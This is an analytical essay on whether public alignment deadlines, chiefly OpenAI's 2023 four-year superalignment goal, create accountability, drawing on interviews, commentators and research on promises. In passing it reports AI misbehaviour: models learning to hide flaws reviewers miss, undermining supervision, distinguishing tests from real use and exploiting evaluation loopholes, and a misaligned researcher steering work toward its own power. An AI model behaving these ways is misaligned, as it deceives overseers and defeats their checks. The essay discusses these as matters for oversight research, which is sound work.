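# Explicit Deadlines in AI Alignment Plans: Do They Make the Problem Visible and Developers Accountable?

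## OpenAI's four-year goal and what was promised

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans) within four years. No such system existed in 2023, and nobody knew how to align one.

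People disagree about whether deadlines like this one do any good. One view is that a public deadline shows everyone the problem is unsolved and gives outsiders a stated result and date against which to judge a company's progress. The opposing view is that companies easily get out of deadlines. A company can drop a deadline by no longer mentioning it, without reporting success or failure. It can redefine the deadline by keeping the date but changing the meaning of what it promised. Or it can reset the deadline by substituting a later date or a new dated goal. OpenAI's four-year goal is a good test of these views because so much of it is on record, from the original wording to the events after OpenAI disbanded the responsible team in May 2024.

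### Why human feedback would not be enough

In 2023 the usual way to align a language model was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, explained the method to Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that summer. Developers show people several responses from a model, ask which they prefer, and use those preferences to train the model. It worked better than Leike had expected. With InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of an ordinary model about a hundred times its size.

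The method depends on people being able to tell a good response from a bad one. Leike expected this to stop working as systems took on harder tasks, and his main example was computer code. Suppose reviewers reward a model whenever they find no bugs in its programs. They want it to learn not to write bugs, but the rewards are equally consistent with learning not to write bugs that humans find. Both lessons produce the same behaviour wherever reviewers can check, and training gives the model a good deal of information about which flaws they miss. Factual questions raise the same problem. Reviewers reward false statements that they believe, and they can't reliably reward true statements when they have no way of knowing they are true.

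OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the announcement of the four-year goal, contains a blunt admission on this point. The company had no solution for steering or controlling a superintelligent system, and its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". A footnote adds that other assumptions might break too. Models might stop generalising well once in use, for instance, or become able to detect and undermine supervision during training. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, gave this part of the announcement an A+ in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, and remarked with approval that OpenAI had written "will not" where it might have written "may not". That is some support for the idea that a deadline makes the problem visible, since the date and the admission arrived together. (OpenAI could of course have made the admission without the date.)

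### What the announcement committed OpenAI to

OpenAI's stated aim was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked what those challenges were. Leike answered that he meant the general technical measures for aligning a superintelligence with a set of human values. The goal did not cover whose values to use, how society should choose them, misuse, or the possibility that well-aligned systems would serve corporations whose interests diverge from everyone else's.

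The goal was still very ambitious. Leike described a system vastly smarter than humans, possibly much faster, and able to work alongside many copies of itself. In a footnote, OpenAI said it used "superintelligence" rather than "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) to stress a much higher level of capability. It chose the more difficult target because it was unsure how quickly the technology would develop. It believed superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

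OpenAI gave the goal to a new group, the Superalignment team. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, who made it his main research focus. Leike told Filan that the team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year, and he doubted that it would pass a hundred within the four years. Other teams remained responsible for the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI also said it planned to share the results widely, and it considered the safety of other companies' models part of the job.

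OpenAI also pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 on the problem over four years. Leike told Wiblin that the secured total included everything the company could already use plus everything it had on order. The pledge was a share of a fixed amount, and one of Wiblin's listeners pointed out that it might look small compared with whatever OpenAI bought later. Leike thought the better comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, against which the pledge was far more than a threefold increase. He told Filan that OpenAI wanted a number large enough to show that it was serious but small enough to leave sufficient computing power for training its leading models.

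Leike added that the computing power was for the problem, and that another team that was better at running things at scale might end up using much of it. The announcement also gave no yearly schedule, and this omission was part of a dispute that Fortune (2024) later reported.

### The plan to automate the research

The team planned to have AI work out how to align a superintelligence. Leike told Wiblin that he did not know how to do it and that perhaps no living human could. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a human researcher, and then run it on an enormous scale. This system would start by aligning a slightly more capable model, which would help align its successor, and so on up to superintelligence. People would examine and publish the results along the way.

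Automating alignment research is attractive partly because it could greatly multiply a team's output. If people still have to do one task in a hundred, and the tasks take similar amounts of time, the team can produce at most a hundred times as much as before. If they have to do only one in a thousand, the limit is a thousand times. This is why Leike talked to Filan about automating 99% or 99.9% of the work, and why a team of a few dozen people needed so much computing power. Leike assumed that, whatever his team did, others would build models capable of running machine learning experiments. The Superalignment team's task was to make such a model trustworthy enough to rely on for alignment research, because a misaligned one might recommend techniques that looked sound but gave it, or later systems, more power.

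OpenAI divided that task into three parts. Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people evaluate work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. Validation means automatically searching a trained model's behaviour and internal workings for problems, to check whether it is aligned. Adversarial testing means deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the other methods detect them.

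Some of this already had experimental support. Leike told Wiblin about a trial in which people looking for flaws in summaries found 50% more when they had critiques written by a model. Leike wanted validation methods kept separate from training, so that a model could not simply learn to pass the checks. For adversarial testing, he suggested giving the misaligned model a trivial aim, such as running code that does nothing, so that it would harm no one if it succeeded.

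Validation has since become harder in at least one respect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This directly affects any check that relies on observing a model's behavior, but is less clearly a problem for methods that examine the model's internals.

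The plan also assumes that evaluating research is easier than producing it, a premise Leike defended at length. If so, people can supervise an automated researcher even when they could not have come up with its ideas themselves. thezvi argued that this premise fails in exactly the cases that matter, where a system is trying to get something past its evaluators. He also objected that a human-level alignment researcher would already be an AGI, which someone would have to align before it could help, and he compared the handover from each model to the next to a game of telephone in which errors accumulate. When Filan raised similar worries, Leike answered that the system could work on small, self-contained tasks without long-term goals of its own. He added that it would not have to compete in a market, so the team could accept a less capable system that it trusted more. That seems a fair reply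 for the first automated researcher, but a weaker one for later ones, which would have to be much more capable.

Filan asked Leike whether the four years covered only the automated researcher or also the alignment of much smarter systems. Leike said they covered both and called the automated researcher an "instrumental goal". So a working automated alignment researcher in July 2027 would not, on its own, meet the four-year goal.

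### What would count as success

In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that it would count the problem as solved only if it also produced "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". OpenAI therefore could not meet the goal just by declaring success. Leike told Wiblin that it is very easy to convince yourself you have done well at something you care about, so outside experts and auditors would have to look at the data and the code. He told Filan that his own team was badly placed to audit OpenAI's systems because it was not independent of the company.

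In the same footnote, OpenAI said it hoped its findings would let the company and the wider community "plan appropriately" even if it did not reach "a very high level of confidence" in its solutions. This does not commit OpenAI to any particular action, such as pausing training or limiting what it releases. thezvi responded warmly to most of the announcement but wanted it to address failure more explicitly.

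One of Wiblin's listeners proposed that OpenAI promise not to deploy systems above some level of capability without a broad scientific consensus that alignment was solved for systems of that kind. Leike did not make that promise, but replied that OpenAI would have to convince the scientific community in the end, because the world would not let it build something catastrophically dangerous.

### Why four years

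Leike told Filan that the team chose four years because it wanted a goal that was really ambitious but felt achievable, and whose results would still be usable if AI progress turned out to be very fast. He told Wiblin it was "a middle ground" because nobody knew how much time there was, and he wanted a deadline he thought the team could meet. When asked a listener's question about whether four years was simply when he expected AGI, Leike said that the future was very uncertain, that many of his colleagues thought systems could become far more capable within a few years, and that he would love to have the problem solved well before anyone needed the solution.

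So the four years were not a forecast of how long the research would take. Leike told Filan that he put the chance of some version of the plan eventually aligning superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. When Filan mentioned that the effort's chance of success was 15% on a play-money prediction market, Leike pointed out that this figure was for success within four years, which could be much harder.

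Lateness did not trouble thezvi much. He wrote that if the work took six years, perhaps the four-year target had kept it from taking seven. It is reasonable to want that from a deadline, but this view treats the date as a way to motivate researchers. Outsiders who want to measure progress against the date need to know about a two-year delay.

Leike also told Filan that the date depended on the pace of AI progress, a condition that does not appear in the announcement. If progress slowed, there might be no model good enough to do useful alignment research. (The team had tried GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and found it not smart enough.) The project would then take longer, though Leike thought the delay would matter less because the danger would also be further off. If progress sped up, superintelligence might arrive before the four years were over, and the team would have to change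 its plan. Leike took this possibility seriously because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. He argued that only automated researchers could do alignment work fast enough to keep up.

Both conditions are sensible research planning, and Leike gave Filan some rough interim milestones. But the conditions make the deadline less firm than "in four years" suggests. A team with nothing to show in July 2027 could say that the models had been too weak to help, and outsiders would have to judge whether that was true.

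### The promise to report failure

Filan asked what would happen if capable models existed on schedule, but scalable oversight or the study of models' internal workings proved harder than the team expected. "We have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal," Leike said, adding that the team was accountable to that goal. He said the next step would depend on the state of the world. There might be some way to get more time, or the approach might have been misguided and the team should change course.

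Leike went a little further with Wiblin, saying that if capabilities had run ahead of alignment, the team would have to publish its evidence so that others could see everything it had tried and why it had not yet succeeded. The team would then argue that AI companies should put more resources into the problem and slow down. However, OpenAI's board, not Leike, had the final say on releasing a system.

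He told Filan that he most feared a less clear-cut outcome, in which a company has a system that is probably aligned, a few experts are still worried, and every week of delay costs a great deal of money (he imagined a billion dollars). He thought nobody would release a system that everyone agreed was misaligned, so the danger lay in not knowing whether a system was aligned. On this view, an honest report on how far alignment had come would be valuable even if the goal could not be reached.

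Leike made these promises in interviews. The announcement contains no commitment to report failure. It includes a plan to share more about the roadmap later but gives no timetable for progress reports, and it names nobody who would do the reporting if the team's two leaders left.

Four years from the announcement is 5 July 2027, which matches the "mid-2027" that Leike gave Filan. By 5 December 2026, 41 of the 48 months had passed and the goal was unmet. Reed (2026), summarising an interview recorded in June 2026, reports that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks full-blown superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. That would put it around mid-2028 or mid-2029, a year or two after OpenAI's deadline. Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but he sees no compelling evidence yet that they will keep working once AI passes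 human level.

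## The case for stating a deadline

A deadline could be useful even if OpenAI doesn't meet it. Other people can learn from the date and hold the company to it, and it might also make researchers work faster. A date that is good for one of these purposes can be bad for another.

### What people can do with a date

Anyone who promises a solution by a future date is admitting that they don't have one yet. OpenAI said this outright in its 2023 announcement, so people who read the whole announcement didn't have to infer it from the deadline. But many people only see an announcement second-hand. The Decoder's news report on the launch, *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment*, included the four-year deadline, so a reader who saw nothing else could infer that the problem was still unsolved.

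A deadline suggests that alignment is a problem someone can finish solving. In reactions that thezvi collected, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that nobody can just "solve" alignment, because engineers never "solve" the safety of cars or turbojets either; they keep improving it. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, agreed that there is no single problem to solve once and for all, though she was keen on efforts to plan ahead. So a deadline may mislead people about what alignment involves, or reassure them too much, even though it also conveys that current methods are not enough.

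A deadline also lets people compare when a solution is due with when the danger is expected, which they can't do with an undated plan. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive "this decade" and aimed to know how to align it by July 2027. Meeting that deadline would leave about two and a half years to spare if superintelligence arrived at the end of 2029, but would be too late if it arrived in 2026. Readers began making this comparison at once. In an online discussion of the announcement, some took the four years as a clue to OpenAI's own forecast and found it surprisingly soon, while others already expected something similar.

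A deadline lets people work backwards to what should exist at each stage. Filan asked Leike where the team would want to be after two years if it was on course to finish in four. Leike said that after three years, in mid-2026, he would want to be mostly done with the automated alignment researcher, provided that models were capable enough. A year earlier, in mid-2025, he would want a set of techniques that the team trusted to align that researcher, with the overwhelming majority of the remaining work being engineering.

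This schedule gives automated researchers one year, from mid-2026 to mid-2027, to work out how to align superintelligence. That is very little time for what may be the hardest part, since Leike expected the eventual solution to look quite different from current methods. Outsiders can debate whether a year is enough only because the schedule has a deadline.

A deadline also sets a day when people can expect to hear from a company. Without a deadline, the company can go quiet without anyone noticing. On 5 July 2027, people will have a reason to expect a report from OpenAI, and they can ask why if none appears.

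thezvi gave a good reason to want failure out in the open. He said he would happily take a 0.1% chance of success if the other 99.9% brought common knowledge that the project had failed, along with many lessons about how not to align an AGI. He was much more worried that the team would wrongly believe it had succeeded and that OpenAI would then build the system. A deadline can't stop people from fooling themselves, but it does give everyone else an occasion to ask for the evidence.

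A date is also easy to quote. When OpenAI announced new goals for automating AI research in October 2025, a journalist at The Information singled out the "very specific" dates that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave. Employees can bring up such a date in a meeting, and legislators can cite it in a letter, as US senators did in 2024 with OpenAI's computing pledge.

### Two companies in year two

Suppose that in July 2023 one company announces that it is working on alignment, and another announces that it aims to solve alignment in four years. In July 2025 a journalist calls them both.

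The first company can truthfully list the papers it has published and the researchers it has hired. The journalist can ask whether it is still working on alignment, which it is, and whether it has made progress, which it almost certainly has. Unless the company has given up, it is hard to think of an answer that would contradict its original statement. It could give the same answers whether it was nearly finished or had no idea what to do next.

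The second company has used half of its time. The journalist can ask whether it still expects to finish in July 2027. If its schedule resembles Leike's, she can ask which techniques it now trusts to align an automated alignment researcher, and where other researchers can read about them. She can ask whether its forecast for superintelligence has moved and, if superintelligence now looks closer, whether the company has brought its alignment date forward too. (She might also ask who is responsible for the goal. OpenAI had disbanded its team by July 2025.)

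The second company can still refuse to answer, or answer vaguely, but refusing to say whether a goal still stands reveals more than refusing to discuss progress in general. The journalist also can't check most of the answers herself, which is a harder problem. Some useful measures don't need a deadline. Either company could publish the share of its computing power that it uses for alignment, and an auditor could check that figure more easily than a claim to be on schedule.

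### Reactions in July 2023

Many people who worry about AI risk welcomed the announcement. One reader in an online discussion thought it was the frankest official statement any leading AI company had made about human extinction. Another had not felt so hopeful in a long time, and wanted Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main competitors, to do even better. These reactions support deadlines only modestly, because the first reader was struck by the passages on extinction, the possible arrival of superintelligence within the decade and the limits of current methods, rather than by the four-year goal.

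thezvi called the announcement "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower" while remaining deeply sceptical of the plan to automate the research. Liron Shapira, who also campaigns on AI risk, came closer to praising the deadline itself. He pointed out that OpenAI had not needed to expose itself to accusations of failing to meet its own standard, and that it had done so anyway.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wanted OpenAI to go further and make a binding commitment to abandon research on more capable AI if it had not solved alignment within four years. He said that without such a commitment, the company's talk of safety was empty public relations. Shapira thought the commitment was the obvious next step.

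thezvi would have welcomed a promise to halt work beyond some level of capability, and thought that OpenAI had already implied something like it. But he worried that a binding promise would make it easier for OpenAI to fool itself, or other people, into thinking that the team had succeeded. I.e. the more a company stands to lose by missing a deadline, the more it stands to gain by declaring victory. That makes OpenAI's footnote about convincing the wider research community more important than it might look, since a company that judged its own success would be under the most pressure exactly when the judgement mattered.

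### The cost of backing down

Shapira's point about exposure has a close counterpart in the study of international crises. Governments can easily bluff, so an adversary needs some reason to believe a threat. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a test of endurance in which either side can fight, give way or raise the stakes at any point. Leaders who give way suffer "audience costs", such as a loss of political support at home, which grow the longer the public standoff lasts. Leaders who are willing to risk these costs therefore reveal something about how determined they are. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down.

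The same reasoning might apply to a company. If OpenAI would lose staff, customers or political goodwill by abandoning a public deadline, it has a reason to keep working towards the goal, and outsiders have a reason to believe it will.

In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Weeks (2008) identified three conditions for audience costs. An audience must have the means and incentive to punish the leader, it must think that backing down is worse than never having made the threat, and outsiders must be able to see that punishment is possible.

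The audience can be insiders rather than voters. Weeks found that most autocracies signal their resolve about as well as democracies do, because senior figures in the regime can often remove the leader. Researchers at an AI company have some of the same power, since they are hard to replace and could leave together. But they would have to coordinate, because people who move against a leader do well if enough others join them and badly if they act alone. Each needs to know what the rest will do, and a deadline could help by giving everybody the same day on which to judge the results. However, Weeks argues that insiders rarely turn on a leader when their own fortunes depend on that leader staying in power, and employees who own shares in their company have a similar reason to stay quiet.

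It is less clear that OpenAI's audience would think a missed deadline worse than no deadline. thezvi wrote that there was "absolutely no shame in failing or taking longer". That is a generous and sensible attitude to difficult research, but if OpenAI's supporters all share it, they won't penalize the company much for missing a deadline. Miller might, but he already distrusted OpenAI.

Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs also depend on a free press, because the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn whether a leader's policy succeeded. Journalists can easily report that OpenAI's July 2027 deadline has arrived, but they will have more trouble finding out how much of the alignment problem the company has solved.

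Snyder and Borghard (2011) also cast some doubt on whether audience costs matter much even in international crises. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, they looked for these costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoided clear commitments because they wanted to stay flexible. Publics cared more about whether a policy was good than whether the leader had been consistent, and Snyder and Borghard found no case of a dovish public punishing a leader for failing to carry out a threat. If people treat AI companies the same way, they will judge OpenAI mainly by how safe its systems are, and the broken promise will have little effect on their judgment.

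Snyder and Borghard support one part of the case for dates. They argue that when a leader warns of unspecified consequences at an unspecified time, the public can't pin the leader down for inconsistency. A deadline specifies the time, but it leaves open what counts as a "core technical challenge". They also describe how leaders escape commitments. A leader can say that the threat didn't cover this particular case, that a token gesture has already fulfilled it, or that the real response will come later. A company can redefine or reset a deadline in much the same way.

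I think the bigger difficulty with the comparison is that a leader can usually choose to carry out a threat, while OpenAI can't choose to solve alignment. Alignment may be too hard to solve, and an audience has less reason to punish a company for that. The theory fits better where the company controls the outcome, as with Leike's promise to report failure and the halt that Miller demanded. OpenAI can decide whether to publish a report in July 2027, and it could decide whether to stop training more capable models.

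Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes between tying one's hands, which creates costs later if one doesn't follow through, and sinking costs, which means incurring them up front, as when a government mobilises troops. A deadline can only tie hands. OpenAI's pledge of computing power looks like a sunk cost, and Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, called it a strong signal for roughly that reason. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was less impressed, because companies need to steer their models anyway in order to sell them. And in July 2023 OpenAI had only promised the computing power over the next four years, so until OpenAI delivered it, the pledge tied its hands just as a deadline would.

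### Deadlines as a spur to work

Even if nobody outside the company enforced the deadline, it might still make the research go faster. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham found that people with specific, difficult goals generally do better than people who are trying to do their best. The effect depends on people being committed to the goal, being able to reach it and getting feedback on their progress, and it tends to be weaker on complex tasks. When people don't yet know how to do something, a goal of learning how, such as finding several workable strategies, can help them more than a goal of achieving a particular result.

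The Superalignment team had plenty of commitment in July 2023, but feedback was more of a problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, asked Leike how he would know if the team was failing or moving too slowly. Leike replied that the team would measure progress on separate parts of the research, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and watch how quickly the technology developed.

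thezvi thought it would be fatal to judge progress on superintelligence by the alignment of a current model. Methods that worked on GPT-5 might fail on something much smarter, and methods that would eventually work might fail on GPT-5 because it was not capable enough. Leike answered that a better-aligned GPT-5 would not mean the team had solved the whole problem. But its techniques had to start working on some model before the automated alignment researcher arrived, and GPT-5 was a good candidate. This seems right to me for the automated researcher. It gives the team much less feedback on the final goal.

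Nobody knew how to align superintelligence, and Locke and Latham favour learning goals when people don't yet know how to do a task. Leike's aim for mid-2025, to know which techniques could align an automated researcher, is close to a learning goal. The theory therefore supports that milestone better than it supports the four-year goal as a whole.

If a deadline is meant to speed up the work, missing it is not necessarily a failure, which is why thezvi was relaxed about lateness. But nobody observes how long the work would have taken without the deadline, so a company that finishes late can always say the deadline helped.

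The two purposes also call for different dates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a diligent company has a 20% chance of meeting a very ambitious deadline and a negligent one has a 5% chance. The diligent company will miss it 80% of the time and the negligent one 95%, so a miss multiplies the odds that the company was negligent by only about 1.2. Now suppose the deadline is easier, and the diligent company has a 90% chance of meeting it and the negligent one a 40% chance. A miss then multiplies those odds by six.

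An ambitious deadline may motivate a company, but if the company misses it, outsiders learn very little about how hard it tried. (They would learn more if the company met it.) The four-year goal probably falls somewhere in between, since Leike wanted it to feel achievable. Outsiders would learn more from several easier milestones along the way, especially ones that depend mostly on effort, such as publishing a progress report.

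### Public goals in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have continued to make both arguments. Anthropic's 2026 *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists public goals in four areas, including alignment. Many of the goals require different departments to work together, and Anthropic hopes that publishing them will act as a "forcing function" for this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the company had hoped for the same effect from its earlier safety policy, and had also wanted competitors to adopt similar policies.

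This is mostly an argument from ambition, as it concerns how Anthropic gets its own staff to act. In the policy that requires the roadmap, Anthropic describes the goals as "ambitious, yet achievable" and "not hard commitments", although it plans to grade its progress on them in public. Public grading would give outsiders some of what they want from a deadline, but Anthropic would be grading itself. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals once its models reach a certain threshold for automating research and development. That is firmer, but still weaker than a commitment to reach the goals.

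In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's distinction between goals and commitments irritated thezvi because he thought its "commitments" weren't really commitments either. He didn't object in principle to a company having both, which seems fair. A company that labels its goals honestly is easier to hold to its commitments, provided it still makes some.

OpenAI's case for dates is closer to the yardstick argument. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes chief executive Sam Altman's answer in October 2025 to a question about when AGI would arrive. Altman thought the term had become "hugely overloaded" and preferred to aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and define what that meant. He acknowledged that OpenAI might totally fail, but thought being open about the goal was in the public interest. OpenAI also gave an earlier date, September 2026, for an automated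 "research intern".

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal, meaning that it had a system to which people could give clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also argued that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside AI companies. The announcement gives supporters of deadlines some encouragement, because OpenAI named a month and reported back when it came. But OpenAI relied on its own measurements, and a success is easier to report than a failure.

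These arguments don't quite make a case for putting dates on alignment. Anthropic defends public safety goals in general, and OpenAI's dates are for automating AI research, with alignment as one use of the resulting system. Still, the dates allow a useful comparison. In 2023 Leike wanted the automated alignment researcher to be mostly done by mid-2026, a year before the deadline for the four-year goal. OpenAI now expects to have its automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after that deadline. The two systems may not be equivalent, but if they are similar, the tool meant to solve alignment would arrive too late to meet the original goal.

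## The case against relying on stated deadlines

Sceptics think a company can miss a deadline without ever having to admit it, even if it set the deadline sincerely, as OpenAI may have done in July 2023. Some also think deadlines do harm, because they make people comfortable with a company building something it doesn't know how to control.

### Dropped, redefined and reset deadlines

Companies often drop a deadline, or stop mentioning it, because the people who promised to meet it leave. Those people argued for the goal, know what they meant by it, and would be embarrassed to see it fail. Their successors have their own projects and little reason to report on someone else's. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team less than a year into the team's four-year deadline.

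OpenAI has since broken up another team with a long-term purpose. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that in 2026 the company reassigned the team's seven employees. OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". This team wasn't responsible for the four-year goal, but its breakup shows how easily a company can reassign the people working towards a distant aim.

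People can also drop a deadline without leaving. In the reactions that thezvi collected, the AI researcher Sherjil Ozair said that Sutskever tries every viable approach and isn't quick to declare any of them a failure. Some ideas stop getting attention when others look more promising. Ozair admired this, and it may be a good way to do research, but a team that works like this might never decide that it has failed.

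A company can redefine a deadline only if the original terms were loose, and people disagreed about OpenAI's terms from the start. In an online discussion of the announcement, one person reported hearing from an OpenAI insider that the four-year goal was really to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Leike told Filan that the four years also covered aligning much smarter systems. If the insider's version became the accepted one, OpenAI could declare success in July 2027 before doing the hardest part.

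The computing pledge also changed as people repeated it. It covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but Nat McAleese, a member of the team, wrote of "20% of all of OpenAI's compute", and *AISN #14*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter from that month, reported that OpenAI had dedicated 20% of its compute to alignment. Neither version was necessarily meant to mislead. But when several versions of a promise circulate, a company can later pick the easiest one to keep, and people did come to dispute what OpenAI had pledged.

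Resetting a deadline is even easier, because announcing a new date takes almost no effort and may win the company some attention. A company that replaced its four-year goal with a new four-year goal every three years would always have a public deadline at least a year away.

Some deadline resets are honest. Leike told Filan in advance that the project would take longer if AI progress slowed, and a company that finds a problem harder than expected ought to change its forecast. An honest company would mention the old date and explain why it no longer holds. If it announces only the new date, people who have forgotten the old one won't know that the project is late.

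### Why a distant date is cheap

A company that announces an ambitious goal gets publicity and goodwill immediately, and perhaps some good recruits. If it misses the goal, the embarrassment comes years later and may fall on someone else. Suppose, for illustration, that a research leader has a 20% chance of leaving each year. The leader has an 80% chance of still being there when a one-year deadline arrives, 41% for a four-year deadline and about 1% for a twenty-year one.

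*Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on why people so often predict that radical change is twenty years away. Twenty years is near enough to get attention but far enough away to allow for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. It may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong. Corporate climate targets raise a similar worry, since the average chief executive of a large US company stays in the job for only seven years, according to Canary Media's *Corporate net-zero climate goals*.

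By Bostrom's standard, a four-year deadline was quite brave, because Leike and Sutskever could expect to still be working in July 2027, with their reputations at stake. But people often change jobs mid-career, and someone who has left OpenAI can't report on its behalf.

Some evidence suggests that executives make bolder predictions when they won't be around for the results. The University of Arkansas' *CEOs Issue More Optimistic Earnings Forecasts in Terminal Year of Employment* describes a study of chief executives who left between 1997 and 2009, including 272 who retired. In their last year, they gave more optimistic forecasts of the earnings their companies would report after they left. Executives who are about to retire usually know it, but Leike and Sutskever had just started a team and were hiring for it, so the study gives little reason to think they made a bold promise because they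 planned to leave.

In a much larger study, Majzoubi, Murray and Mayew (2026) used language models to analyse promises in more than 69,000 earnings calls, in which listed companies discuss their results with investors. Chief executives promised more when they needed credibility, for instance when they were new to the job or had just missed an earnings target. When the future was uncertain, they promised less, with later or vaguer dates and less specific content. Vague wording gives an executive what the researchers call a "zone of acceptable fulfillment", a range of results that could all pass for keeping the promise.

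*The Power and Peril of CEO Promises*, from the Fuqua School of Business, puts the average horizon of such promises at about 11.5 months, so OpenAI's 48 months was more than four times as long. OpenAI set a precise date, unlike many executives facing uncertainty, but "core technical challenges" was vague enough that many outcomes could count as keeping the promise. The long horizon isn't suspicious in itself. Promises about sustainability averaged 33.7 months, and Bill Mayew, one of the researchers, thinks this is because the underlying problems take a long time to solve, not because companies want to delay accountability. OpenAI could give the same explanation for its alignment deadline.

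The study also found that each additional promise a chief executive delayed or didn't deliver was associated with about 22% higher odds of dismissal, which sceptics have to explain. Mayew argues that promises are credible because breaking them can hurt. Some of the association may come from companies that are doing badly, since they break more promises and would probably sack their leaders anyway. Most of these promises also fall due within a year or so, and directors can often check the result easily, such as whether the company has opened a hundred new centres. It is much less obvious that a board would dismiss anyone over a four-year research goal whose results it couldn't assess.

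### Deadlines as false reassurance

A deadline can also mislead when the company is completely honest about it. A construction company that says a bridge will take four years can base its estimate on other bridges. Nobody has ever aligned a superintelligence, so OpenAI had no such experience to go on, but "in four years" sounds much the same in both cases. The deadline makes an open scientific question look like a project on schedule. If a solution is due in July 2027, it seems reasonable to keep building more capable systems in the meantime.

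Some of the strongest criticism in July 2023 was about relying on stated deadlines. Shapira had praised OpenAI for setting a standard that it could fail to meet, but later that month he wrote an opinion piece for The Information headlined "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead". These positions are compatible, because one can admire a company for stating a goal without thinking that the goal entitles it to keep building.

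A commenter in an online discussion made a longer version of Miller's complaint about empty public relations, calling the effort "cynical PR window-dressing" intended to reassure naive observers. The commenter objected mainly to the plan to automate alignment research. Because the plan required a very capable AI system, OpenAI could say that it had to push ahead with such systems to protect people from them. The commenter thought that an ethical company would stop until it had alignment methods that researchers, regulators and the public trusted. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, summed up the plan as "build AGI in 4 years and then tell it to solve alignment". thezvi wasn't sure how unfair this summary was.

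Another participant in the online discussion defended OpenAI, arguing that it assumed more reckless people would build such systems if it didn't, and that alignment methods probably need testing on increasingly capable models. This is a serious argument for continuing to build, but it doesn't depend on OpenAI having a deadline for solving alignment.

Other researchers might also be too easily reassured. A commenter in the same discussion worried that people would conclude OpenAI had alignment covered and work on something else, while OpenAI hired engineers who might have tried different approaches elsewhere. But the announcement could equally have drawn people into the field, and the commenter offered no evidence either way.

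In the Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Tamlyn Hunt, who works on philosophy and neuroscience, extended the objection to safety efforts in general, including OpenAI's. Hunt argued that these efforts enable irresponsible development because people believe somebody will have the solutions in time. This argument relies on a much stronger claim, taken from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, that nobody can ever reliably control superintelligence. Yampolskiy was slightly less pessimistic, telling Hunt that the research might raise the chance of success from 1% to perhaps 2%.

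Hunt also asked Leike what would happen if AI suddenly became vastly more capable before anyone had a strong solution. Leike replied, "You already know the answer to this question." The reply was not reassuring, but far more people would have heard about the four-year goal than about this exchange, and the objection concerns the impression most people get.

Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that OpenAI keeps building because of the date. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) discusses the company's decision to slow its work on frontier models because of safety concerns, with about a year of the four-year term left. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly think they can't safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone. Pachocki wrote that racing forward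 at all costs seems "absurd" given the stakes. Competition therefore looks like a more important reason for these companies to continue than any belief that alignment is on schedule. The objection may still apply to the public and legislators, who could impose the restraint but might see less need for it if they think a solution is due next year.

### What silence tells outsiders

In reply to the worry about dropped deadlines, supporters argue that people learn something about a company when it misses its deadline and says nothing.

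Suppose outsiders think a company is equally likely to be serious or unserious about its promises. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a serious company reports a missed deadline 80% of the time and an unserious one 20% of the time. Silence after a missed deadline is then four times as likely from an unserious company (80% against 20%), so it lowers the probability that the company is serious from 50% to 20%. A company that never gave a date would have avoided this loss of credibility.

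Missing a stated deadline changes what people think of a company only if they remember the date and know that the company missed it. This is especially hard to know for interim milestones, such as the one Leike gave Filan for mid-2025, because a company might not announce those even when it reaches them.

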